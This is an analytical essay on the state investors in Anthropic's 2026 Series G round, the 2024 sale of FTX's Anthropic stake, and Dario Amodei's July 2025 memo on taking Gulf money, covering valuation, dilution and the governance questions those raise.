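# The investors in Anthropic's February 2026 Series G and the question of Gulf and Singaporean state money

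## The February 2026 round and the investors it named

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, Daniela Amodei, its president, and five others founded it in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that businesses use to write software and do a growing range of office work. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion in a private funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. The round was its Series G (private companies name successive rounds by letter). GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and the US investment firm Coatue led it. Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of five co-leads, and the other investors named included the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Temasek, a second Singaporean state investor. "State funds" below means GIC, MGX, QIA and Temasek, though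 their legal forms differ.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The identity of the shareholders therefore matters somewhat more than usual.

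### Why the company wanted so much money

Anthropic needed the money mostly for computing power. Training a leading AI model and running it for customers takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which a developer has to commit to paying for years ahead. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025). It had also committed $50 billion to building data centres in the United States. In February 2026 its annual "run-rate" revenue, which scales up a recent short period to twelve months, was $14 billion. Revenue on this measure had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, but it would not have covered commitments of that size.

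The commitments then grew much faster than the cash went out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The same reading has the company raising $141 billion over its life and still holding $131 billion of it, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. This is an odd position for a company that kept asking investors for more. A start-up usually raises money to cover losses it is already making. Anthropic was, on these figures, mainly raising money against bills that had not yet arrived. (It may have looked less comfortable in January, when The Decoder wrote that the company expected to break even for the first time in 2028.)

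### How a late private round works

A private company chooses its investors, and it normally settles the price and terms with one or two lead investors before it brings in the rest. The leads usually invest larger sums and have their own lawyers for the negotiations. Morgan Lewis (2026) advised GIC "as lead investor" in Series G, while Orrick represented Anthropic. "Co-lead" is a looser title for an investor that anchors the round with a sizeable investment or has some influence over the terms. "Significant investor" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic used the phrase for 30 further backers it chose to name, and it published no threshold for inclusion.

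Two numbers describe the price. The pre-money value is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the post-money value is that figure plus the new money. For Series G:

- pre-money value: $350 billion
- new money: $30 billion
- post-money value: $380 billion

Some articles give Anthropic's valuation in the round as $350 billion, the pre-money figure, and others as $380 billion, the post-money figure. The Series G investors together acquired roughly 7.9% of the company, which is the $30 billion they invested divided by the post-money valuation.

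The investors bought preferred shares, which carry some financial protection that the common shares of founders and employees lack. *Anthropic IPO*, a data page from Forge, which runs a market in private companies' shares, lists the terms: a 1.0x non-participating liquidation preference, a 6% non-cumulative dividend, and the right to convert each preferred share into one common share. Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for 0.263% of the company, and somebody later buys all of Anthropic for $100 billion. A 0.263% share of that price would be $263 million, but the liquidation preference lets the investor take back the original $1 billion instead, ahead of the common shareholders. If the buyer pays $1 trillion, the investor does better by converting to common shares and taking 0.263% of the proceeds, about $2.6 billion. "Non-participating" means the investor cannot collect both. The dividend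 matters less, because "non-cumulative" means that a dividend the board doesn't declare in one year is not owed in the next.

The $380 billion figure is therefore slightly high, because it applies the price of a protected share to every share, protected or not. The protection was also temporary in practice, because preferred shares normally turn into common shares when a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic did nine months later.

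### From $10 billion to $30 billion

The earliest money in the round came from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which committed on 18 November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them. The companies announced the commitment themselves, but the claim that it would be part of Anthropic's next funding round came from Bloomberg Law, which cited a person familiar with the matter.

Over the next three months, everything published about the round's size also came from press reports citing anonymous sources. On 7 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion "before the new investment", with GIC and Coatue planning to lead. By 27 January the target had doubled to about $20 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal*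 (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic meant to secure $10 billion to $15 billion of that almost at once and collect the rest over the following weeks. Two days before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put the figure at "more than $20 billion" and reported that MGX was close to joining. The company gave its own figure for the first time on 12 February, when it announced $30 billion.

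The $10 billion of early January and the final $30 billion are not directly comparable, because only the second figure includes money from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Decoder noted at the time that the $10 billion came on top of the two companies' investments. Anthropic said the $30 billion included "a portion of the previously announced investments from Microsoft and NVIDIA", but did not give the size of the portion. The two companies had promised at most $15 billion, so the other 37 named investors and any unnamed ones must have supplied at least $15 billion, and possibly much more. The part of the round that started at $10 billion therefore grew by at least half. The $20 billion figure in between is harder to interpret. The Financial Times gave it for "venture capitalists and other investors", which seems to exclude the two technology companies, but Stock News' *AI Unicorn Anthropic's Latest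 Funding Frenzy*, an unsigned article from 22 January, reached a total above $20 billion only by including their $15 billion.

The pre-money value stayed at $350 billion throughout. Three days before the announcement, Fernholz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic closes in on $20B round* that demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise twice what it had planned, and attributed its hurry to competition among AI developers and the cost of compute. With that much demand, Anthropic could have raised its price, but it sold more shares at the same price. A $10 billion round at that valuation would have given new investors 2.8% of the company, while the $30 billion round gave them 7.9%. The difference came out of existing shareholders' stakes and made room for more investors.

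### The roster

Anthropic named 39 investors: two leads, five co-leads, 30 "significant investors", and Microsoft and NVIDIA. The announcement does not describe any of them, and below the two leads it lists them alphabetically within each rank. The table groups them by type instead.

| Kind | Leads and co-leads | Other named investors | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| State fund | GIC (lead), MGX | Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek | 4 |
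| Venture firm | Founders Fund, ICONIQ | Accel, Addition, AMP PBC, Bessemer Venture Partners, General Catalyst, Greenoaks, Insight Partners, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures, NX1 Capital, Sequoia Capital | 13 |
| Hedge fund or crossover investor | Coatue (lead), D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer | Alpha Wave Global, Altimeter, Appaloosa LP, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, Whale Rock Capital, XN | 10 |
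| Asset manager | | Baillie Gifford, affiliated funds of BlackRock, Fidelity Management & Research Company, Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Sands Capital | 5 |
| Bank | | Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives, JPMorganChase (through its Security and Resiliency Initiative and Growth Equity Partners) | 2 |
| Private equity | | Blackstone, TowerBrook, TPG | 3 |
| Technology company | | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 2 |
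| Total | 7 | 32 | 39 |

Venture firms buy minority stakes in private companies, traditionally young ones. Hedge funds mostly trade listed securities. Crossover funds buy both listed and private shares, often investing in a company a year or two before it goes public. Asset managers such as Fidelity invest savings and pension money. Private equity firms more often buy whole companies, but in this round they bought small stakes in Anthropic.

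Some of the placements are judgement calls. Jane Street is a trading firm that invests its own capital and is not really a hedge fund. ICONIQ began by managing wealthy families' money. The Morgan Stanley entry is the bank's fund-management arm and could sit one row down. AMP PBC and NX1 Capital are the hardest to place, and the venture row is a best guess for both. None of these choices affects the count of state funds.

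The state funds are four of the 39 names on the list, but they hold one of the two lead positions and one of the five co-lead positions. Two of them, GIC and QIA, were also among the investors Anthropic named in its Series F round of September 2025, and GIC (2026) described its part in Series G as building on that earlier investment.

### What a billion dollars bought

The rounds on either side of Series G show what happened to a stake bought in it.

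| Round | Date | New money | Pre-money value | Post-money value | Share going to new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $170 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $350 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

Take an investor who put exactly $1 billion into Series G. It received 1/380 of the company, or 0.263%. Fifteen weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced Series H, a letter that few private companies ever reach, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. If the investor bought nothing in that round, its percentage fell, because Anthropic had issued new shares to other people. This is dilution. The Series H money took 6.7% of the enlarged company, everyone who was there before kept 93.3% of what they had, and so:

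- stake after Series H: 0.263% × (900 ÷ 965) = about 0.245%
- value of that stake: 0.245% × $965 billion = about $2.37 billion

The percentage shrank by about a fifteenth while the value more than doubled. An investor interested only in returns would accept that, but one that wanted a say in the company would lose some influence with each round unless it kept buying.

That sum assumes Anthropic issued no other shares between February and May, but it evidently did. Forge lists the main price per share as $259.14 in Series G and $589.01 in Series H, which is 2.27 times as high. At those prices, the $1 billion bought about 3.86 million shares, which were worth $2.27 billion in May, or 0.236% of the company. The difference of roughly $100 million between the two estimates went to whoever received the extra shares.

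Forge's data also complicate the 7.9% figure, because some Series G shares sold for less than the full price. The $30 billion came in four blocks. About $29.2 billion bought shares at the full price of $259.14, another $501 million at $233.22, exactly 10% less, and $278 million at $20.93. Prices like the last one probably come from convertible notes, which are earlier loans that turn into shares at a price fixed in advance. That $278 million bought 13.3 million shares, worth $3.4 billion at the full price. By share count, the Series G investors ended up with about 8.7% of the company. The 7.9% figure is still right for investors who paid full price, presumably including those who were new in February.

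The last of these sales was public. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share and sold 980 million shares, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, with another $26 billion coming from a private placement, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. This put the company at just under $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, that is, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive later, as CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported. (The $83 can't be set against Forge's $259.14 to work out a gain or a loss, because the number of shares changed in between.)

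### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic disclosed the total raised but not how much each investor contributed, and an investor's rank on the list is a poor guide to the amount. The only individual figures come from press reports from before the round closed. In January the two leads, GIC and Coatue, were each expected to invest about $1.5 billion, according to Stock News. In February MGX, a co-lead, was discussing "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg Law. If the January expectation held, GIC and Coatue together supplied about a tenth of the round. If MGX invested less than $1 billion, it bought less than 0.263% of the company.

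Anthropic's list of 39 investors may also be incomplete. The Financial Times had expected two existing backers, G Squared and Factorial Funds, to take part, but neither is on the list. They may have dropped out or invested too little for Anthropic to call them significant.

The terms that Forge publishes cover only who gets paid first and how much. An investor in a private company can also bargain for a board seat, a non-voting observer seat, or regular access to the company's accounts. Investors often put such rights in side letters, which are private agreements between the company and one shareholder. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't mention whether any Series G investor received such rights, in a side letter or otherwise.

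The third gap bears most directly on state money. Most of the private firms in the table invest money from clients called limited partners, who usually stay anonymous when the fund buys something. Pension funds, universities and sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds owned by states, all invest this way. A venture or crossover fund on the list could therefore be putting Gulf or Singaporean state money into Anthropic under its own name. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether any did, so the four state funds that bought shares openly are only the minimum number with money in the round.

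The list of investors shows that funds belonging to three governments have a direct stake in Anthropic, but not how large the stakes are or what terms came with them. Such a list would be unremarkable for most technology companies of this size, but Anthropic had argued publicly that advanced AI is dangerous in the wrong hands, and only seven months earlier Dario Amodei had written to staff about the drawbacks of taking money from the Gulf. This raises the questions of what a state can get from owning a fraction of a percent of such a company, and whether accepting state money is consistent with Anthropic's stated reasons for caution.

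## The 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares: Saudi money refused, Emirati money accepted

One of the Abu Dhabi government's investment companies bought shares in Anthropic in March 2024, almost two years before Series G. The seller was the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, and Anthropic had reportedly barred Saudi Arabia from buying. Anthropic received none of the money, but the sale forced it to decide, perhaps for the first time, which Gulf states it would accept as shareholders.

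### How FTX came to own 8% of Anthropic

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, ran the exchange from the Bahamas. He took in billions of dollars from customers, lenders and investors and spent much of it on things such as luxury property and stakes in start-ups, including Anthropic. CryptoRank's *Saudi investors barred from FTX’s Anthropic stake sale over national security concerns* (2024) traces the connection to the effective altruism movement, through which Dario and Daniela Amodei came to know Bankman-Fried. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

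FTX's trading affiliate, Alameda, made the investment under an October 2021 agreement. Alameda paid $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic, and later fundraising diluted the stake to 7.84%, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*, which cites Reuters. The purchase price implied a value of about $3.7 billion for the whole company.

FTX collapsed in the second week of November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw money that it no longer had. Bankman-Fried handed control to John J. Ray III, a restructuring executive, and the group filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The new managers had to gather what was left (the "estate") and repay FTX's creditors. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which they wrote so that creditors could vote on a repayment plan, promised payment entirely in cash. The managers therefore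 had to sell FTX's shares in private companies, including Anthropic, before they could use them to repay creditors.

An attempt to sell the shares in June 2023 failed, which benefited creditors because AI companies were rapidly becoming more valuable. In February 2024 the estate asked the court for permission to sell in portions. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* quotes the estate's plan to choose "optimal and appropriate" moments after Anthropic's own "capital raising efforts", so the two sellers would not compete for the same investors. Judge John Dorsey approved the request on 22 February. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) gives two recent valuations of Anthropic, $15 billion and $18.4 billion, which put the stake's value between $1.2 billion and $1.4 billion.

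### Anthropic's say over the buyers

The investment bank Perella Weinberg managed the sale for the FTX estate, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*. On 22 March, CNBC reported that several sovereign wealth funds were interested and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money. The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* (2024) quotes this part of CNBC's report. CNBC attributed the exclusion to "people familiar with the matter", but only one of them gave the reason, national security.

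That is fairly thin evidence for the motive. The Block's account also names no Saudi fund and no bid, so Anthropic may have turned down an actual offer or may just have told the bankers not to look for one. (A later article, The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, has FTX doing the ruling out. This looks like a slip, since it cites the same CNBC report.)

CNBC also reported that the Amodeis had the right to challenge prospective investors but were not taking part in the sale talks. According to CryptoRank, they did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government.

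The sale contract supports the claim that Anthropic had a say. The *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) of Clifton Bay Investments, the FTX company that held the shares, transferred them free of other people's claims but left in force any transfer restrictions in Anthropic's shareholder agreements. The papers for each closing included Anthropic's consent to the sale and to the buyer's admission as a shareholder. The shares were also subject to a right of first refusal, which normally lets a company or its existing investors buy the shares themselves by matching an outsider's offer. Anthropic could therefore probably have blocked any particular buyer, but if it had rejected every good offer, it would soon have ended up in court with the estate.

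Excluding Saudi Arabia could have cost FTX's creditors money. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could add new buyers, and one who offered a higher price could displace those already on the list. Saudi Arabia might have made such an offer.

### Who bought

The estate signed with 24 buyers on the day CNBC's report appeared. It sold them 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of its holding, for $884.1 million. Every buyer paid $30.0045 a share, and the sale closed on 8 April.

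| Buyer | Shares | Sum paid | Part of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment Company (Mubadala) | 16,664,167 | $500.0 million | 56.6% |
| Jane Street | 3,332,833 | $100.0 million | 11.3% |
| Funds managed by Fidelity | 1,499,775 | $45.0 million | 5.1% |
| HOF Capital | 999,850 | $30.0 million | 3.4% |
| Golden Arc and Iron Pine | 833,208 | $25.0 million | 2.8% |
| A Forge investment fund | 833,201 | $25.0 million | 2.8% |
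| 18 others | 5,302,857 | $159.1 million | 18.0% |

Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried once worked as a trader, and Fidelity also invested in the Series G. Among the smaller buyers in the FTX sale, the Ford Foundation paid $5 million, one individual paid $20 million, and several others were companies set up to hold Anthropic shares for clients.

Abu Dhabi formed ATIC, the Advanced Technology Investment Company, in 2008. ATIC soon bought a majority of the US company AMD's chipmaking business, and the government later transferred ATIC to Mubadala, as The National's *Mubadala takes ownership of ATIC* reported. The schedule of buyers in the sale agreement has "(Mubadala)" after the company's name, so Anthropic and the court both knew the money was Mubadala's. Mubadala is also a founding partner of MGX, the Series G co-lead.

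ATIC paid $500 million, the same amount FTX had paid for its entire stake less than three years before, but got a much smaller share of the company. If the whole FTX holding was 7.84% of Anthropic, the estate sold about 5.2% and ATIC got just under 3%. A stake of that percentage would have cost about $11 billion in Series G. Later rounds will have diluted ATIC's holding, and ATIC may have sold some or all of it since. If it kept the shares, Abu Dhabi's interest in Anthropic after February 2026 was larger than MGX's investment alone, because Mubadala is not one of the 39 investors that Anthropic named in that round.

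The price valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion, between the two valuations in circulation, so the estate does not seem to have sold cheaply. FTX called it "a premium of over 267%" on the original cost. The shares sold for $884 million, 2.65 times their cost of $333 million (two-thirds of the original $500 million), so the managers presumably meant that they got back about 2.67 times what FTX had paid.

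The estate sold the remaining third, about 15 million shares, in a second sale a couple of months later. The price was again about $30 a share, which raised some $450 million, and the venture firm G Squared was the largest buyer. The two sales brought FTX's creditors around $1.3 billion. Bloomberg's *FTX Clear to Repay Customers as Firms Seek Slice of $1 Billion* (2024) reported that the court approved a plan that October to repay FTX's customers in full, though at the low cryptocurrency prices of November 2022. The Anthropic money helped only a little, since the estate expected to have $12.8 billion in cash.

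### Whether the shares carried votes

The Anthropic shares that FTX sold probably carried no voting rights. Press reports at the time described them as class B shares without voting rights, but the sale agreement calls them Series B preferred stock. A reporter could have confused the two terms, since "Series B" is only the name of a funding round, while "class B" often marks shares with fewer votes or none.

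Clifton Bay Investments' agreement is weak evidence against the press reports that the shares carried no votes. It bound every buyer to Anthropic's existing shareholder agreements, including a voting agreement of January 2024. Investors in start-ups use voting agreements to fix in advance how they will vote on directors, which would be pointless for someone with no vote. But companies often have all their preferred shareholders sign the same papers, whether or not they can vote.

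If the reports were right, ATIC gained a financial interest but no formal power over how Anthropic was run. It may also have gained access to some company information, because the buyers joined an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements commonly entitle larger holders to see a company's accounts and buy into later rounds, but the sale agreement does not reproduce this one's terms.

### What could separate Riyadh from Abu Dhabi

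Anthropic did not publicly explain why it refused Saudi money but accepted Emirati money. "National security" alone does not explain the difference, because the concern could apply to both countries. Both are wealthy Gulf monarchies and US security partners that do a great deal of business with China.

The best security argument for treating Saudi and Emirati money differently is ATIC's own history. By 2024 it had owned advanced chip factories for about fifteen years, including one in Malta, New York. UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi-based ATIC plans expansion of New York semiconductor plant* (2014) put the planned further investment there at $9 billion to $10 billion and the workforce at over 2,000. The US government was therefore familiar with ATIC and had long tolerated it as an investor in a sensitive industry. A Saudi fund had no similar record in chips. This could have been Anthropic's reason,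 but nothing in the reporting suggests that it was.

Concerns about China also weaken the argument. In early 2024 Washington's main worry about Gulf AI was Abu Dhabi, and members of Congress wanted an investigation of dealings between its leading AI company, G42, and Chinese technology firms. The US export rules for advanced AI chips, tightened in October 2023, required licences for sales to both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If Anthropic feared that an investor might pass technology or information to Beijing, the Emirates were at least as doubtful a choice as Saudi Arabia.

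Saudi Arabia did have the worse reputation. In 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and US intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation. The crown prince also chairs the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund and the obvious Saudi buyer. Many of Anthropic's staff and customers would reasonably have objected to that connection. But that objection is more about morals or reputation than national security, and the two states differ on it only in degree. Emiratis can't vote out their rulers either, and a brother of the UAE's president chairs Mubadala.

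Convenience is another possible reason for accepting the Emirati money. Mubadala was ready to take more than half of the shares on offer, and without it the estate had buyers for only $384 million. The estate had also dealt with Abu Dhabi before, in March 2023, when Al Nawwar Investments, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, agreed to buy FTX's interest in a Sequoia fund for about $45 million. Anthropic could refuse Saudi Arabia with little consequence as long as another large buyer was available, but refusing both might have delayed the sale or lowered the price.

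Reputation and convenience together seem to explain the choice better than national security does, at least based on public information. Anthropic may have had information about particular Saudi investors that it did not share.

It is also unclear whether the refusal kept out Saudi money invested through funds, since funds with unnamed clients bought a good part of the shares that ATIC did not. The estate required each buyer to complete a questionnaire, which may have included a question about the source of the buyer's money. Without such a check, a ban on Saudi buyers would have excluded only those who applied in their own name.

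### A sale by somebody else

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it never invited Abu Dhabi to invest. FTX chose to invest in 2021, the bankruptcy forced the sale, and the estate's bankers found the buyers. The $500 million went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic could not come to depend on it and owed ATIC no favour. Anthropic also issued no new shares. Abu Dhabi took over part of a stake previously held by a company run by a fraudster, which many people would consider an improvement.

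How much this excuses depends on how much control Anthropic had, and the refusal of Saudi money is the best evidence that it had some. If Anthropic could keep out one government, letting in another was a choice, even if it did not seek that government's money. Anthropic was involved in the sale in other ways too. The estate had told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. Three days after signing with the buyers, the estate revised the terms so that it could release Anthropic from legal claims. The release was valuable to Anthropic because the estate was suing other recipients of FTX's money to get it back.

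Anthropic therefore bore some responsibility for ATIC's stake, but less than it would for an investor it had approached itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), an article on the Series F round, calls Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic "had previously ignored". This is true of the company's own fundraising but not of its ownership, since Abu Dhabi had bought nearly 3% of its shares eighteen months earlier.

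Anthropic never made its refusal of Saudi money a published policy. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment itself. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* noted that Anthropic had not said whether its position on Saudi Arabia had changed.

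## The July 2025 memo on taking Gulf investment

Amodei announced the change of course in a Slack message, telling Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025. Somebody leaked it to WIRED, which published excerpts the next day. The full text has never been made public, so any account of Amodei's argument relies on passages that a journalist chose. He may have answered some of the obvious objections in the parts that WIRED left out.

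### What Anthropic had said before

The memo was awkward because Amodei had already published a fairly definite view of AI and dictatorship. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, saw no strong reason to expect the technology to favour democracy by itself. It argued that AI would probably make propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on, much more effective. Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and wanted democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people.

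Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead partly for military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries, on condition that they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad.

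Critics of the memo usually quote the essay's line about democracies setting the terms but leave out its offer to undemocratic countries. Under that offer, a country like the Emirates might receive benefits if it agreed to something in exchange. Selling shares to the Gulf states is a different bargain, because they would get part of the profits for investing in Anthropic, without having to support anything else.

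By early 2025 Anthropic was lobbying along the lines of the essay. After the Paris AI summit in February, Anthropic said that democracies had to lead in AI and that the supply chain, including chips, needed governing. It later defended the diffusion rule, a Biden administration regulation that capped exports of advanced chips to roughly 150 countries. In Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, the company warned that without strong controls the data centres for training the most advanced models could move overseas, as the solar panel and battery industries had. It wanted American firms to build them in America. (Amodei had been cooler about the rule a little earlier. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* quotes him calling it of "less immediate concern".)

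In May 2025 President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, and he rescinded the diffusion rule on the day he landed in Riyadh (Phenomenal World, 2026). The Saudis pledged up to $1 trillion of investment in the United States and secured the right to import 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments agreed on a data-centre campus with a planned five gigawatts of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

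Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) described worries in Washington that the deals might let chips reach China through the Gulf, and that American companies might build more and more of their data centres in the region. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered that the alternative was to exclude "resource-rich friends", according to DW. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, thought the deals should be judged by whether the United States had used its considerable leverage to reduce the risks.

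Anthropic was on the losing side of this dispute. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Ben Buchanan had opposed the administration's efforts to make a Gulf deal. Buchanan was a main architect of the diffusion rule and was by then working for Anthropic. Less than ten weeks after Trump landed in Riyadh, Amodei told staff he would ask two of the same governments for money.

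### The argument

Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, and The American Bazaar reproduce several of the passages that WIRED published. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The Middle East has "easily $100B or more" of capital to invest. Without it, Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier, meaning among the few companies with the most capable models.
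2. Handing the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments is dangerous, because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment does not hand it over.
3. Investors could still gain some "soft power" from the implicit promise of money in later rounds. Anthropic should see how much it can raise without accepting conditions, which is probably many billions, and hold firm if investors ask for more.
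4. Anthropic had wanted a central authority to stop AI companies from growing ever closer to the Gulf. That failed, and a company that holds back alone is at a disadvantage.
5. It is consistent to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then, if the ban fails and everyone else does it, to do it reluctantly too.

Amodei also conceded that the investments would probably enrich "dictators". By contrast, he thought serving customers in the region was a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude.

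### How badly Anthropic needed the money

Amodei's figure of $100 billion was about the right scale, as Anthropic went on to raise $108 billion in Series F, G and H together. It would have sounded extravagant in July 2025, because it was more than seven times the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in its next round. Gulf money was already helping Anthropic's competitors. An Emirati state investor had backed Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI announced in January 2025.

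Still, a company can need a great deal of money without needing it from these particular investors. "Substantially harder" is also a weaker claim than "impossible". How much harder depends on how much the Gulf funds eventually contributed and who else was willing to invest.

The memo's argument also depends on the premise that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes the company's founding thesis as having two halves. The first is that powerful AI is coming whatever safety-minded developers do, so they have to be among the leaders. The second is that by competing on safety they can pull their rivals into a "race to the top". Readers who accept this thesis will think that turning down capital would harm safety as well as reduce profit, while those who don't will see the memo as mostly about a company that wants more money.

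Even a sympathetic reader has reason to be a bit suspicious of the premise, because it could justify almost any fundraising. Saudi money would also help Anthropic stay at the frontier, and so would cheap electricity and land in Abu Dhabi. Amodei clearly didn't think the premise justified everything, since he ruled out the data centres, so the limits have to come from the rest of the argument.

### Who else gains

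Amodei answered his own point about dictators by saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for a business to follow. He is right, but hardly anybody holds that principle, since any company that sells software to the public has some terrible customers. The memo put in doubt a much narrower principle, that an AI company that worries about authoritarian governments should not sell them part of itself. A business can follow that one fairly easily if it can find other investors, and Anthropic had followed a version of it when it refused Saudi money in 2024.

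A Gulf government's potential profit from investing in Anthropic is small relative to its wealth. An investor who put $1 billion into Series G had a paper gain of about $1.37 billion by the end of May 2026. That is about 0.26% of the $524 billion that the Qatar Investment Authority held, according to Bloomberg, and a gain of that size is very unlikely to change what Qatar's government can do at home or abroad. People who think it is wrong to do business with such governments at all have a reasonable objection, and it applies however small the sum is. But if the worry is about danger, the profits matter much less than any access or influence that comes with the shares.

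### Whether money is separate from the supply chain

The memo's argument depends mostly on the distinction between money and the supply chain. The obvious objection is that money buys compute, which is mainly what Anthropic wanted it for. Spending the Gulf money on salaries would not help, because that would free other money for chips. On this view, a Gulf fund that invests in Anthropic is investing in the AI supply chain, regardless of the contract's wording.

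That is true, but paying for something doesn't give you possession of it. Take two ways in which a government might put $1 billion into Anthropic's work:

- A state company builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic trains its models there. The government controls the building, the chips, the electricity and the law that applies to the staff. In a dispute it could cut the power, seize the hardware or try to copy the trained model.
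- A state fund buys $1 billion of new shares, and Anthropic spends the money on data centres in the United States. In a dispute the fund can complain, or sell its shares if it finds a buyer. It can't get the money back from Anthropic or walk into the data centre.

The government still holds something Anthropic needs after the first deal, whereas Anthropic already has what it needed after the second. So the distinction is reasonably sound for a small stake without special rights, even if Anthropic spends all the money on compute.

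Gulf investment probably does not help the entente strategy by paying for computing power in America that might otherwise have been built in the Gulf. Governments that were pledging up to a trillion dollars could buy Anthropic shares and still afford their own data centres. They were short of chips, and investing in Anthropic does not reduce the number they can import.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its customers. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's work on national security policy, told US senators that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred access for companies majority-owned by entities from restricted regions such as China. The test is majority ownership, which means control, and a fund that owns a fraction of a percent of Anthropic falls far below that threshold. The comparison is limited because the rule covers customers, not shareholders, but it suggests that Amodei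 did not invent the distinction for the memo.

This argument is weaker if the investors don't want to keep investment separate from chips and data centres, and they may not. The May 2025 deal combined them. According to Semafor, it was meant to make up for some of the chip companies' lost sales to China and to bring in investment for American AI companies, including for their data centres. A government that is trying to build an AI industry may buy shares partly in the hope of getting chips, a data centre or a closer relationship later. Amodei expected this, and wrote that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to "some of these other things". "Purely financial" therefore describes the deal Anthropic wanted to sign, and the fund investing in it could have hoped for something quite different.

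The distinction also covers only one purchase at a time. Anthropic would have to raise money again, and a rich government would then have what the company needed.

### Holding firm

Amodei deserves some credit for raising the problem of soft power himself. His remedy was to refuse if an investor asked for more than shares, which deals with explicit requests but is much less useful when nobody asks for anything.

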